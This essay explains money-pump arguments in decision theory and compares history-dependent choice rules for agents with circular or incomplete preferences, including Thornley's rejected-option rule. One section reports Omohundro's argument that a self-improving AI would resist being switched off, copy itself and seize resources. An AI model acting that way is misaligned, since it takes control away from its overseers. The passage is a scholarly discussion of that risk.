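# Choice rules that forbid trading back, and the memory they need

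## Paying to trade in a circle

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of offers after which an agent has paid for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, usually preferences that run in a circle. A related argument concerns preferences that leave some options uncompared. One response is to change the preferences. Another is to keep them and add a rule about history, such as never returning to something the agent gave up. An agent can follow such a rule only if it keeps some record of its past.

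Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates the circular case with a story set in 1955. A university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate prefers A to B, because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the much higher pay outweighs the lesser title.

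The candidate starts with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the candidate pays him $20 to trade A for C. The candidate then pays another $20 to trade C for B, and a third $20 to trade B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less. Since the candidate's preferences have not changed, the dean can start again.

The candidate's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". People can have circular preferences like these without being confused. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz discusses a shortcut across a lawn. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible damage, so crossing once more always looks better than not doing so. But many crossings ruin the grass, which is worse than never crossing at all. These preferences form a circle even though each comparison is sensible.

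### Indifference and preferential gaps

The formal definitions all use one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y, but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent when each is at least as preferred as the other. When neither is, the agent has a preferential gap, written X || Y. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps.

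Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent may pick either option. You can tell them apart by changing one option slightly. A souring of X, written X-, is X made worse in some respect the agent cares about, for example by taking away a dollar. A sweetening, written X+, is X made better.

Someone who cares only about money is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, and adding one more bill to either pot settles the choice. In a preferential gap, a small improvement like this may not settle the choice. For example, the owner of a long-lost wedding album may have no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and the album's return (B). Because the two are so different, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave the owner without a preference, even though the egg with a dollar is clearly better than the egg without it.

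Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small changes as part of what a gap is. Without it, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical effect, because relabelling every case of indifference as a gap would make the agent no easier to exploit.

Sourings also explain why the candidate pays the dean. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, it presumably does so by some margin, so it should still prefer X at some small price. Without this assumption, an agent with circular preferences could avoid losing money by never being willing to pay for anything.

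### What foresight changes

The candidate in the dean's office chooses myopically, treating each offer as if it were the only one. That weakens the charge of irrationality. If the dean knows what is coming and the candidate does not, the loss may show only that the dean was better informed. For this reason, Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both require that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance.

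An agent with that knowledge can use backward induction, which means predicting what it would choose at the last step and then working back to the present. Consider a slightly simplified version of the dean's scheme, in which only the last trade costs money. The agent starts with A and may swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A-. If it refuses a trade, the series ends. Its preferences are circular as before, and it also likes A- more than B and likes C more than A-.

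- At the third offer the agent would swap B for A-, because it prefers A-.
- At the second offer, accepting B therefore means ending up with A-. Refusing means keeping C, which the agent prefers. It would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting C therefore means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade and stops, having lost nothing, so the money pump fails even though the agent's preferences are still circular. Rabinowicz finds that the agent also trades once and stops when every trade carries a small fee. This happens because an agent that correctly predicts where its first trade will lead makes that trade only if it prefers the final result to what it already has.

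This protection depends on how the offers are arranged. An exploiter can pump even an agent with foresight by repeating a refused offer or asking for payment at the start. Backward induction also assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and it is incompatible with a rule that makes rational choice depend on history.

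### A weaker pump for uncompared options

Preferential gaps allow a different kind of loss. Suppose the agent owns the egg, A, and has a gap between the egg and the album, B. The gap is wide enough to also cover A-, the egg minus a dollar. So A || B and A- || B, while A ≻ A-.

An exploiter offers the agent the album (B) in exchange for the egg (A). The agent does not prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The exploiter then offers the egg back, minus a dollar (A-). The agent does not prefer the album to that either, so it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it has the egg again but is a dollar poorer. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

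In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require every step towards the loss. The dean's scheme is forcing for a myopic agent, since the candidate strictly prefers each new contract. The egg-and-album pump is non-forcing, since the agent's preferences permit both trades but require neither. It is an unreliable way to make money, because if the agent keeps the album, the exploiter has only exchanged an album for an egg.

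Ordinary backward induction gives little help here because the agent cannot predict its choice at the second offer, which its preferences do not settle. Gustafsson argues that the agent should therefore refuse the first offer. Refusing leaves it with A, while accepting leads either to B, which it does not prefer to A, or to A-, which is worse. He then constructs a longer money pump that is forcing against agents who take this precaution, and concludes that rational preferences must be complete.

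A seemingly simpler solution lets the agent trade the egg for the album but has the agent then refuse to take back a worse egg. This refusal is consistent with the agent's preferences, but Gustafsson denies that rationality requires it. In his view, once the egg is gone, the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost and should not affect the second choice.

### The argument that AI systems will repair themselves

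In 2007 these puzzles became part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on AI that could understand and modify its own program. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement would push such systems towards a single design, the rational agent of economic theory.

That agent is an expected-utility maximizer: it gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In symbols, X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when

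Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where u(o) is the utility of outcome o, and p_X(o) and p_Y(o) are its probabilities under X and Y. Numbers cannot go round in a circle, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. So an expected-utility maximizer has neither circular preferences nor preferential gaps.

In a talk at the Singularity Summit, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy to achieve. He used the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up such resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so keeps driving around the bay. Evolution removes such faults only in situations that arise. He described a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in a car bumper, which its ancestors had never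 encountered. But a self-improving system could search for its own vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them, and would have a reason to remove each one it found. Omohundro held that a system with none left must behave as an expected-utility maximizer.

Omohundro thought the consequences could be dangerous. A machine that values only winning chess games cannot win any after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he warned that such a machine would also try to copy itself and steal resources. If the argument works, designers cannot count on avoiding these dangers by building a system without a utility function, because the system will give itself one.

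*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities (2017)* still uses the idea. In its example, someone pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. They end up with the original slice and a penny less. The essay calls this a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy, in this case keeping the first slice, would have done strictly better.

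The step from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility has two weak points. The first is completeness, the assumption that all outcomes are comparable. In a November talk, Omohundro (2007) acknowledged that the theorem he relied on requires this assumption. He defended it on the ground that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes: "It has to make a choice!" But the person choosing between the egg and the album makes a choice too. Picking one does not show that an extra dollar would have changed the choice, so having to choose does not rule out gaps in preferences.

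The second point concerns the remedy. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that even if exploitable agents predictably lose assets, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. This matters more for Omohundro than for Gustafsson, whose claim is about what rationality requires and who says explicitly that he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. Omohundro was making a prediction. In the 2008 talk he said that a system would want to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", so defending his prediction requires comparing the resources that the available repairs would use.

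Replacing one's preferences with a utility function may take considerable resources, though Omohundro thought it would take few. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute the choices that the axioms of rationality require, so agents have to approximate them. The paper also cites Sami Petersen's 2023 rule for choosing over time, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. If a rule can do that, an AI with preferential gaps could stop the losses without closing the gaps.

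It is less clear whether a rule about history helps someone with circular preferences. Suppose the candidate in the dean's office refuses to take back any contract they have given up. The first two trades go ahead as before, but the candidate won't buy back A in the third, so the dean collects only $40. The candidate has still paid $40 to end up with B, despite starting with A and preferring A to B throughout. The rule ends the circle without preventing the loss, so much depends on exactly what such a rule forbids.

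## What the different rules forbid

Besides the rule against taking back anything you once gave up, at least three other rules could end the dean's scheme or the trade in eggs and albums. They stop the agent at different points, and one of them doesn't use the agent's history.

### Four rules

Suppose the agent holds h and would hold x after accepting an offer. Both h and x include the agent's money, so getting contract C for $20 gives a different x from getting it for free.

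- The held-item ban: the agent lists the items it has held and given up, and refuses x if the item it would receive is on the list. Its preferences play no part in the refusal.
- The completion ban: the agent refuses x if accepting would complete a money pump, that is, if x is a souring of something it could have kept for free. To apply this rule, it must know what it has held and what it has paid.
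- The rejected-option rule: the agent lists the options it has turned down, and refuses x if it strictly prefers any of them to x.
- The strict-improvement rule: the agent accepts if x ≻ h and refuses otherwise. It keeps no list.

The two bans and the rejected-option rule can forbid a trade but never require one. When they allow a trade, the agent follows its preferences, so it accepts something better, refuses something worse, and may do either if it has a preferential gap. The strict-improvement rule alone determines whether the agent accepts each offer.

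The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the rejected-option rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he argued against the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. He took the policy of keeping the album after giving up the egg and extended it to all decisions. "Turning down" an option includes giving up something the agent could have kept, as well as refusing an offer. An agent that swaps the egg for the album has therefore turned down the egg.

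*Why Not Subagents?* gives an exact version of the strict-improvement rule, in which a system accepts a trade from A to B if and only if it prefers B to A. John Wentworth had defended this behaviour in an earlier essay but had changed his mind by the time he co-wrote this one.

### The dean's loop

A candidate who refuses to take back any contract follows the held-item ban and ends up with B and $40 less. The completion ban leads to the same result, because only the return to A would complete a money pump. Paying for C or B does not complete one, since the candidate started with neither and so could not have kept them for free.

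The two bans differ if the dean offers A back together with the $40. Accepting would undo the whole loss. The completion ban permits this trade, but the held-item ban forbids it because the candidate has already given up A.

The held-item ban does limit the fees. Consider a circle of n items,

X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ ≻ X₁,

and an agent that starts with X₁. Every trade it accepts must bring it an item it has never held, and there are only n − 1 of those. If each trade costs f, the agent can lose at most (n − 1)f in fees. For the dean's three contracts that is $40, but for a circle of a hundred items it would be $1,980. The agent also ends up with a poor item. The exploiter moves it from X₁ to Xₙ, then to Xₙ₋₁, and so on until it reaches X₂, which it likes less than the item it started with.

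The rejected-option rule stops the candidate earlier. They turn down A and pay $20 for C, which they prefer even at that price. When the dean offers B, they must refuse because they prefer A, which they turned down. They end up with C and a total loss of $20, which they prefer to never having traded. Backward induction would have led to the same outcome.

However, the candidate prefers B to C, so following the rule meant acting against a preference. The rule can also leave the candidate with no permitted option if the dean repeats the offer. The candidate has now turned down both A and B, so the rule forbids taking B, because A is better. If keeping something counts as choosing it, the rule also forbids keeping C, because B is better. The candidate can avoid this by applying the rule only to new acquisitions, and then they stay with C.

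Thornley's argument avoids this problem because he assumes that strict preferences are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Circular preferences violate this assumption, and he designed the rule for agents with gaps. The rule also saves less money in a longer circle. If the agent ranks only neighbouring items and has wide gaps between the others, the rule blocks only the final step to X₂, so the agent can still pay n − 2 fees before it stops at X₃.

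The strict-improvement rule does not prevent this loop. Every trade in it is a strict improvement, even after the fee, so the candidate keeps trading indefinitely and loses $60 each time around.

### When the payment comes first

The strict-improvement rule does much better if the dean asks for money at the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a scheme of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson designed to work against agents with foresight. In the dean's office, the candidate would start with A, and the dean would offer to let them keep it for $20. If they refused, he would offer to swap A for B for free, and if they refused that too, he would offer to swap A for C, also for free. Accepting any offer would end the series.

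A candidate with foresight reasons backward from the last offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A-, which is A minus $20. They prefer A-, so they pay the dean $20 for the contract they already had.

The held-item ban has no effect on this scheme, because the candidate never takes back anything they gave up. The completion ban forbids the payment, but the candidate then takes B at the second offer. They keep their $20 but end up with a contract they like less than A-, so by their own preferences the ban leaves them worse off than the money pump would have.

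Under the rejected-option rule, the candidate keeps A for free. If they refuse A-, they can't later take B, which is worse than A-. Having refused B, they can't take C, which is worse than B. They can foresee this at the first offer, so they have no reason to pay. But at the last offer they must pass up C, although they prefer it to A.

The strict-improvement rule gives the best result of the four. The candidate refuses A- because it is worse than A, refuses B for the same reason, and accepts C. They pay nothing and get a contract they prefer to the original. A candidate who follows this rule makes no predictions, so the dean can't charge them for protection against their own later choices.

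### The egg, the album and a dollar

The other rules do better with preferential gaps, provided the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. In the single-souring pump, the agent risks swapping the egg (A) for the album (B) and then the album for a worse egg (A-).

All four rules can prevent this, but at different points. The strict-improvement rule makes the agent refuse the first trade and keep A, because it does not prefer the album to the egg. The other three allow the first trade and forbid the second. The completion ban forbids A- because the agent would end up paying a dollar for an egg it could have kept. The rejected-option rule forbids it because the agent turned down A, which is better than A-. The held-item ban forbids it because the agent has already given up the egg, as long as an egg with a dollar missing still counts as the egg.

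A change to the story separates the rules further. Suppose the agent starts with the album and someone offers to swap it for the egg at no charge. The agent refuses, as its preferences permit. The same person later offers the egg minus a dollar. The agent's preferences permit this trade too, and if it accepts, it will have the egg minus a dollar (A-) when it could have had the egg at no charge (A).

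Neither ban applies, because the agent never held the egg and so could not have kept it. The rejected-option rule does apply, because the agent turned down A. So whether the choice is forbidden depends on whether the agent remembers what it could have had or only what it has owned. Under the strict-improvement rule, the agent refuses both offers and keeps the album.

In the single-sweetening case, the agent again starts with the egg (A) and may swap it for the album, but the second offer is now the egg plus a dollar (A+). The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between the album and either version of the egg. The sensible course is to make both trades, or to make the first and keep the album. Keeping the original egg is a dominated strategy, because two permissible trades would have left the agent with the same egg and a dollar.

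An agent that follows the strict-improvement rule refuses the album, never receives the second offer, and keeps A. *Why Not Subagents?* has a similar case about pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They share one pizza, and either can veto a change. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

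This is why Wentworth no longer thinks that a system can refuse to trade in either direction across a gap without following a dominated strategy. The later essay argues that John and David would do better to agree in advance to drop some of their vetoes, chosen at random. They could set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

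The held-item ban fails differently. The agent may take the album, but if someone then offers it the egg and a dollar, it must refuse because it has already given up the egg. It would have to refuse even the egg and a million dollars.

The completion ban and the rejected-option rule both permit the trade to A+, since A+ is better than the egg the agent gave up. But neither requires the agent to end up with A+, because it may still refuse the first offer and keep A. At that point it has not turned down anything better. To forbid that refusal, a rule must also cover what the agent could obtain later, as Thornley's Caprice Rule for whole plans does.

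### Economists on keeping what you have

Economists studied behaviour like the strict-improvement rule long before the debate about AI. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a theory of choice for people who cannot put exact probabilities on events. He dropped the assumption that preferences are complete and added what he called the inertia assumption, that a person leaves the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it.

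Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and can't narrow it down. A ticket pays $100 if it rains. If they care only about the average payoff, buying the ticket for less than $40 is a good deal at every probability in the range. If they already own it, selling it for more than $60 is a good deal at every probability in the range. Between those prices, owning the ticket is better at some probabilities and having the money is better at others. Under the inertia assumption, the person then neither buys nor sells.

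*Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that without completeness, a person could make a series of mutually inconsistent decisions, and that the inertia assumption prevents this. Bewley's condition is slightly weaker than the strict-improvement rule because its "only if" forbids trades that are not improvements but does not require anyone to accept an improvement. A review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), notes that Bewley gives three more precise versions of this basic idea.

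The economist Michael Mandler came to a similar rule from evidence about how people behave. People often keep what they have when offered a reasonable alternative, which economists call status quo maintenance. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that a person's preferences change with what they own. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objected that this treats one person with different possessions as several different agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. He argued that incomplete but unchanging preferences can explain the same behaviour.

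Mandler gives an example with the same structure as the single-souring pump in *Introduction Marginal Utility Matters*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book. A bundle of goods z contains slightly more of everything than a bundle w, and the agent can't rank a third bundle, x, against either. An agent that freely exchanges unranked bundles could trade z for x and then x for w. An agent that maintains the status quo refuses the first exchange, so Mandler regards this habit as rational self-protection. A later chapter, *The Rationality of Choice*, extends this defence to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it.

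Part of this defence is easy to confirm. If strict preferences are transitive and the agent accepts only strict improvements, it ends up with either its starting item or something it prefers to that item. But in the opening chapter Mandler also makes a stronger claim, that an agent that accepts every offer of something it strictly prefers will never end up with anything worse than it could have reached with a different trading strategy. The single-sweetening case is a counterexample. An agent that maintains the status quo keeps the egg, while one willing to trade the egg for the album first could have ended up with the egg and a dollar. The two strategies would do equally well only if someone also offered the egg and a dollar directly in exchange for the egg.

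The strict-improvement rule also forbids more than it needs to. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, found that swaps between options an agent is indifferent between never lead it to an inferior outcome, while swaps between unranked options can. The rule forbids both. An agent that could reliably tell indifference from a missing ranking could accept the harmless swaps and refuse only the risky ones.

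An agent that follows Bewley's or Mandler's rule compares an offer only with what it currently holds, regardless of how it acquired that item. This makes both rules unlike the held-item ban and the rejected-option rule.

### What counts as the same item

The held-item ban does not specify whether an egg the agent has given up still counts as the same item when someone offers it back minus one cent, and the ban's effect depends on the answer.

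If the agent treats any difference as making a new item, the ban does nothing against a money pump, because the agent always gets back what it gave up with less money than before. The dean could also get around the ban by printing a new copy of contract A, since the candidate has never held that sheet of paper.

The agent could instead ignore small differences, for example anything under a dollar. The exploiter then charges $1.01. Having the egg and $1.01 less money counts as a new item, so the agent may take it. After the next round, the agent has the egg and $2.02 less, which counts as new again. The agent can lose any amount this way.

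A similar difficulty arises if items count as the same whenever the agent can't tell them apart. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. Under this standard, whether a cup is on the list of banned items would depend on which earlier cup the drinker compared it with.

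Philosophers have their own reason to want a standard for when two outcomes are the same. Someone with circular preferences might deny being irrational by redescribing the outcomes. They could say that A- differs from "A- when I could have kept A", and that they prefer B only to the second. *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that without a limit on such redescriptions, any series of choices could count as rational. Gustafsson limits them by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them.

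That standard suits his purpose, but it would make the held-item ban ineffective. Rationality does not require anyone to be indifferent to a cent, so under that standard the egg and the egg minus a cent are different outcomes. The ban needs a broader category, such as "the egg, whatever money comes with it". With that category, the ban works whatever the fee, but it also makes the agent refuse the egg and a million dollars.

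The agent could avoid this problem by refusing anything it gave up, and any souring of it, while accepting a sweetening. It would then refuse the egg minus a cent and could accept the egg plus a dollar. The completion ban already comes close to this. It still requires the agent to recognise that the new offer is a worse version of an old holding, which is easy for an egg and a dollar but harder for two job contracts that differ in a dozen clauses.

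Under the rejected-option rule, the agent only has to know whether it strictly prefers something it turned down to what it would get now, not whether two things are the same item. If it cares about a cent, it prefers the egg to the egg minus a cent, so it refuses the trade. Many losses too small for it to care about could still add up to one it does care about, so the agent has to compare each new offer with the original egg as well as with the latest version.

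### Results case by case

The table lists where each agent can end up. If a cell lists several outcomes, the agent's preferences don't determine which one it chooses. The held-item ban treats every version of the egg, or of a contract, as the same item.

| Case | Held-item ban | Completion ban | Rejected-option rule | Strict-improvement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's loop, $20 a trade | B, $40 lost | B, $40 lost | C, $20 lost | Never stops, $60 lost per lap |
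| Dean asks for $20 first | A, $20 lost | B, nothing paid | A, nothing paid | C, nothing paid |
| Single souring: start with A, offered B, then A- | A or B | A or B | A or B | A |
| Start with B, offered A, then A- if A is refused | A, B or A- | A, B or A- | A or B | B |
| Single sweetening: start with A, offered B, then A+ | A or B | A, B or A+ | A, B or A+ | A |

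## Why refusing anything worse than a past refusal stops money pumps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley claims that the rejected-option rule makes an agent with preferential gaps immune to every money pump aimed at those gaps, and that following the rule never forces the agent to choose against a preference. Thornley's short proof of the second claim also explains why the owner of the egg loses nothing by following the rule, while the candidate in the dean's office has to pass up a contract they want.

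### Thornley's proof

The proof makes three assumptions about the agent:

- Its strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance what offers it will get.
- It can use backward induction.

The second and third assumptions give little away, because money-pump arguments already rely on them.

The simplest case has three possible outcomes. At node 1 the agent can take A or move on. At node 2 it must choose between B and C. Suppose it has moved on, turning down A.

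1. The agent knew what node 2 would offer and thought ahead, so it would not have moved on if both B and C were strictly worse than A. At least one of them is therefore not strictly worse than A.
2. Now suppose that the rule makes the agent act against a strict preference at node 2. Then the rule forbids one option, say B, and the agent strictly prefers B to the remaining option, C.
3. The rule forbids B only if the agent strictly prefers A to B.
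4. So A ≻ B and B ≻ C. By transitivity, A ≻ C.
5. Both B and C are then strictly worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

Step 1 assumes that the agent knows the offers and reasons by backward induction, and step 4 assumes that its preferences are transitive. No step assumes that they are complete, so the proof holds however many gaps they have.

Once the agent has traded the egg for the album, the rule forbids it from accepting the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Keeping the album would leave it worse off only if it preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. But then it would also have preferred the original egg to the album, and would not have made the first trade.

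Thornley adds that the proof is easy to extend to larger decision trees. The agent must then compare the options ahead with everything it has turned down, not just with its latest refusal. Suppose it turns down the egg, then the album, and must finally choose between the egg minus a dollar and the album minus a dollar. It may take neither, because each is worse than something it refused. Neither refusal looked like a mistake by itself. The agent could still get the album when it gave up the egg, and after giving up the album it could still get the egg minus a dollar, which it does not rank below the album.

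An agent that checks the final choice against its whole list of refusals will see this dead end and take the album while it can, but one that does not foresee the final choice may reach it.

An agent with foresight can always avoid such dead ends if its strict preferences are transitive and the tree is finite. The tree then contains at least one outcome to which the agent prefers no other. An agent that heads for this outcome never turns down anything better along the way, so the rule never forbids the outcome.

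Immunity to money pumps needs a separate argument. Suppose an exploiter wants the agent to end up with X-, a worse version of an option X that it could have kept for free. If the agent has already turned down X, the rule forbids X-. But the exploiter might offer X- while the agent can still keep X by refusing this offer and all later ones. The rule allows the agent to accept X- in that case, because it has not yet turned down X. The rule still makes refusing safe, because once the agent has refused X-, it will never accept anything worse than X-. Refusing may also leave it with X.

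### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's forcing pump against preferential gaps makes an offer of this second kind. It builds on his view that in the single-souring pump, the agent should never trade away the egg in the first place. *Money-Pump Arguments* derives this view in four steps:

- Trading the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, is irrational as a sequence.
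- An irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, provided the agent's beliefs and preferences are themselves rational.
- The second trade is not irrational, because the agent can no longer get the original egg. This step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which Gustafsson defends later in the book. The first trade must therefore be the mistake.
- Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later. So the first trade is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

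Gustafsson also defends a more general principle, precautionary backward induction. It compares the outcomes that two options could lead to if the agent makes no irrational choices afterwards. The agent should not choose X over Y if X could lead to something worse than a possible outcome of Y, but Y could not lead to anything worse than a possible outcome of X.

The Precaution Money Pump exploits this caution. The agent starts with the egg, A, and gets up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one. The offers are A- at node 1, A-- (the egg minus two dollars) at node 2, the album B at node 3, and B- (the album minus a dollar) at node 4. If the agent refuses all four, it keeps A. It prefers more money with the same item, but has a gap between B and every version of the egg, and between A and B-.

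A cautious agent reasons backward:

- At node 4 it has a gap between A and B-, so it might choose either.
- At node 3, refusing B could therefore lead to B-, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. It would accept B.
- At node 2 it is effectively choosing between A-- and B. It has a gap between them and might choose either.
- At node 1, refusing A- could therefore lead to A--, which is worse than A-, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A-. It accepts A-.

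The agent has paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free. The rejected-option rule changes the calculation at every node.

| Node | Offer | Caution alone | Caution with the rejected-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A- | Accept | Refuse, because refusing can lead only to A or B |
| 2 | A-- | Accept or refuse | Refuse, because the agent turned down A- |
| 3 | B | Accept | Accept or refuse |
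| 4 | B- | Accept or refuse | Refuse and keep A, because the agent turned down B |

Once the agent has refused A-, it cannot choose A-- at node 2, and once it has refused B, it cannot choose B- at node 4. If it refuses at node 1, it can therefore end up only with A, which it prefers to A-, or with B, which it does not rank below A-. The same principle that led it to pay now leads it to refuse. The agent never has to act against a preference, because it does not prefer A-- to either A or B, and it does not prefer B- to A.

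Gustafsson can extend the pump so that the agent first pays a large sum to avoid a long series of similar schemes with smaller payments. This doesn't help the exploiter against an agent that follows the rule, because refusing the large payment still cannot lead to anything worse than paying it.

The protection at node 1 depends on what the agent expects to do later. If it expected to ignore the rule, it would have the same reason to pay as before. It might also pay if it is certain that it would pick the album at node 3, because it might then compare A- only with the album and find a gap between them. Precautionary backward induction prevents this by counting every outcome the agent may rationally choose, even when the agent is certain which one it would pick. So Thornley's claim of complete immunity holds for an agent that combines the rule with precautionary backward induction, but the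 rule alone does not guarantee immunity.

Caution doesn't help in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* also describes. The agent first decides which of two choices to face. One is between A- and B, and the other is between A and B-. Whichever it picks, it might end up with a soured version of something the other choice offered. If picking one choice counts as rejecting the options in the other, the rejected-option rule bars A- in the first case and B- in the second. The agent then gets the album or the egg without paying.

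One can also question the caution itself. At node 3, a cautious agent takes the album because refusing might lead to the album minus a dollar. If the agent were indifferent between the egg and the album, even a small risk of losing a dollar would be a good reason to take the album. But when there is a gap between them, even the certain loss of a dollar from the egg does not settle the choice, so it is unclear why a small risk should. Gustafsson's four-step argument does not involve weighing risks, though, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must still reject one of the steps. Thornley's rule conflicts with the third step. Under this rule, the agent should avoid the second trade but is free to make the first.

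Gustafsson still relies on his argument. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) cite it when they discuss theories with incomplete preferences, such as Bewley's. They then build a new money pump for people whose preferences are complete but who care whether probabilities are known.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Circular preferences violate Thornley's first assumption. The Upfront Money Pump, in which the dean asks for $20 at the start, illustrates the consequence. The offers are A- at node 1, B at node 2 and C at node 3.

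Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) designed the pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* to answer a common objection to backward induction. This method requires working out what an agent would do at every node, including those it can reach only by choosing irrationally. But after an irrational choice, the agent may have reason to doubt that it will choose rationally in future. An earlier pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats refused offers, was open to this objection.

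The new pump avoids the problem because, under backward induction, the agent should accept at every node, and accepting always ends the series. Suppose it were rational to refuse at both node 1 and node 2. The agent would then reach node 3 without having made a mistake, and would take C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational, and it would take B at node 2. It also prefers A- to B, so refusing A- at node 1 was not rational either. The agent must therefore pay at node 1, even if it trusts its later choices only as long as it has made no mistakes.

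The loss can be very large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a version in which the first offer lets the agent keep A for $1,000,000.02. Each later offer costs one cent less, and the offers cycle through B, C and A. If the agent will always pay one cent more for an item it prefers to the next one in the cycle, it accepts the first offer.

As in the dean's office, the rejected-option rule prevents the payment in the three-node version. After refusing A-, the agent can't take B, and after refusing B, it can't take C, so it keeps A without paying. The rule also works for longer circles if the exploiter offers the items in order, because each refused item bars the next. It defeats the million-dollar version too. In both these cases, the agent may have to apply the rule only when acquiring something new, because it might consider A worse than something it refused earlier.

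Losing the chance to take B does not hurt the agent, because it expects to keep A and prefers A to B. The agent does lose out at node 3, where it must keep A although it prefers C.

Thornley's proof fails here. The agent turned down B, and it prefers B to C and C to A. If its preferences were transitive, it would also prefer B to A, so the rule would forbid both A and C at node 3. The agent would have foreseen this and taken B. But it prefers A to B, so the rule permits A and forbids C, even though the agent prefers C to A.

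The clash also makes the protection less reliable. An agent with gaps can follow the rule by declining options it did not prefer anyway. An agent with circular preferences avoids the payment only if it can predict at node 1 that it will decline C at node 3. If it expects to take C, the original reasoning applies and it pays for A-.

### When the rule forbids every option

Circular preferences can also leave the agent with no permitted choice, even if it applies the rule only to new acquisitions. Suppose it has refused A and B and must now choose between C and B-, neither of which it holds. It refused B and prefers B to both of these options, so the rule forbids both.

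In this example, an agent that knew the offers in advance could have avoided the problem by taking A at the start. But foresight is not always enough. In the Three-Way Money Pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, the agent first decides which of three pairs to choose from. Its preferences run A ≻ A- ≻ B ≻ B- ≻ C ≻ C- ≻ A, and the pairs are:

- A- or B, both worse than A;
- B- or C, both worse than B;
- C- or A, both worse than C.

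Whichever pair the agent picks, it turns down an option it prefers to both options in that pair. Unless it already owns one of the items, the rule therefore forbids both options, and the agent can foresee this but cannot avoid it. An agent that followed only its preferences would take the soured option each time.

An agent with transitive strict preferences can always aim for an outcome to which it prefers nothing else in the tree, but an agent with circular preferences may have no such outcome. Gustafsson points out the same problem for the ordinary rule of maximization. That rule permits an option only if the agent prefers no available alternative to it, so it may permit nothing when preferences are circular.

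He discusses a more lenient alternative, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some alternative both to that option and to everything that option beats. One could weaken the rejected-option rule in the same way, so that an option the agent has refused rules out a later option only if it beats the later one in this stronger sense.

In the first pair of the Three-Way Money Pump, refusing A would then bar A- but not B, so the agent would have a permitted choice, though not its preferred one. But the weaker rule would no longer prevent the upfront payment. Refusing B would not bar C, because the agent prefers C to A but does not prefer B to A. For a similar reason, refusing A- would not bar B. The agent would expect to take B at node 2, so it would pay for A- at node 1.

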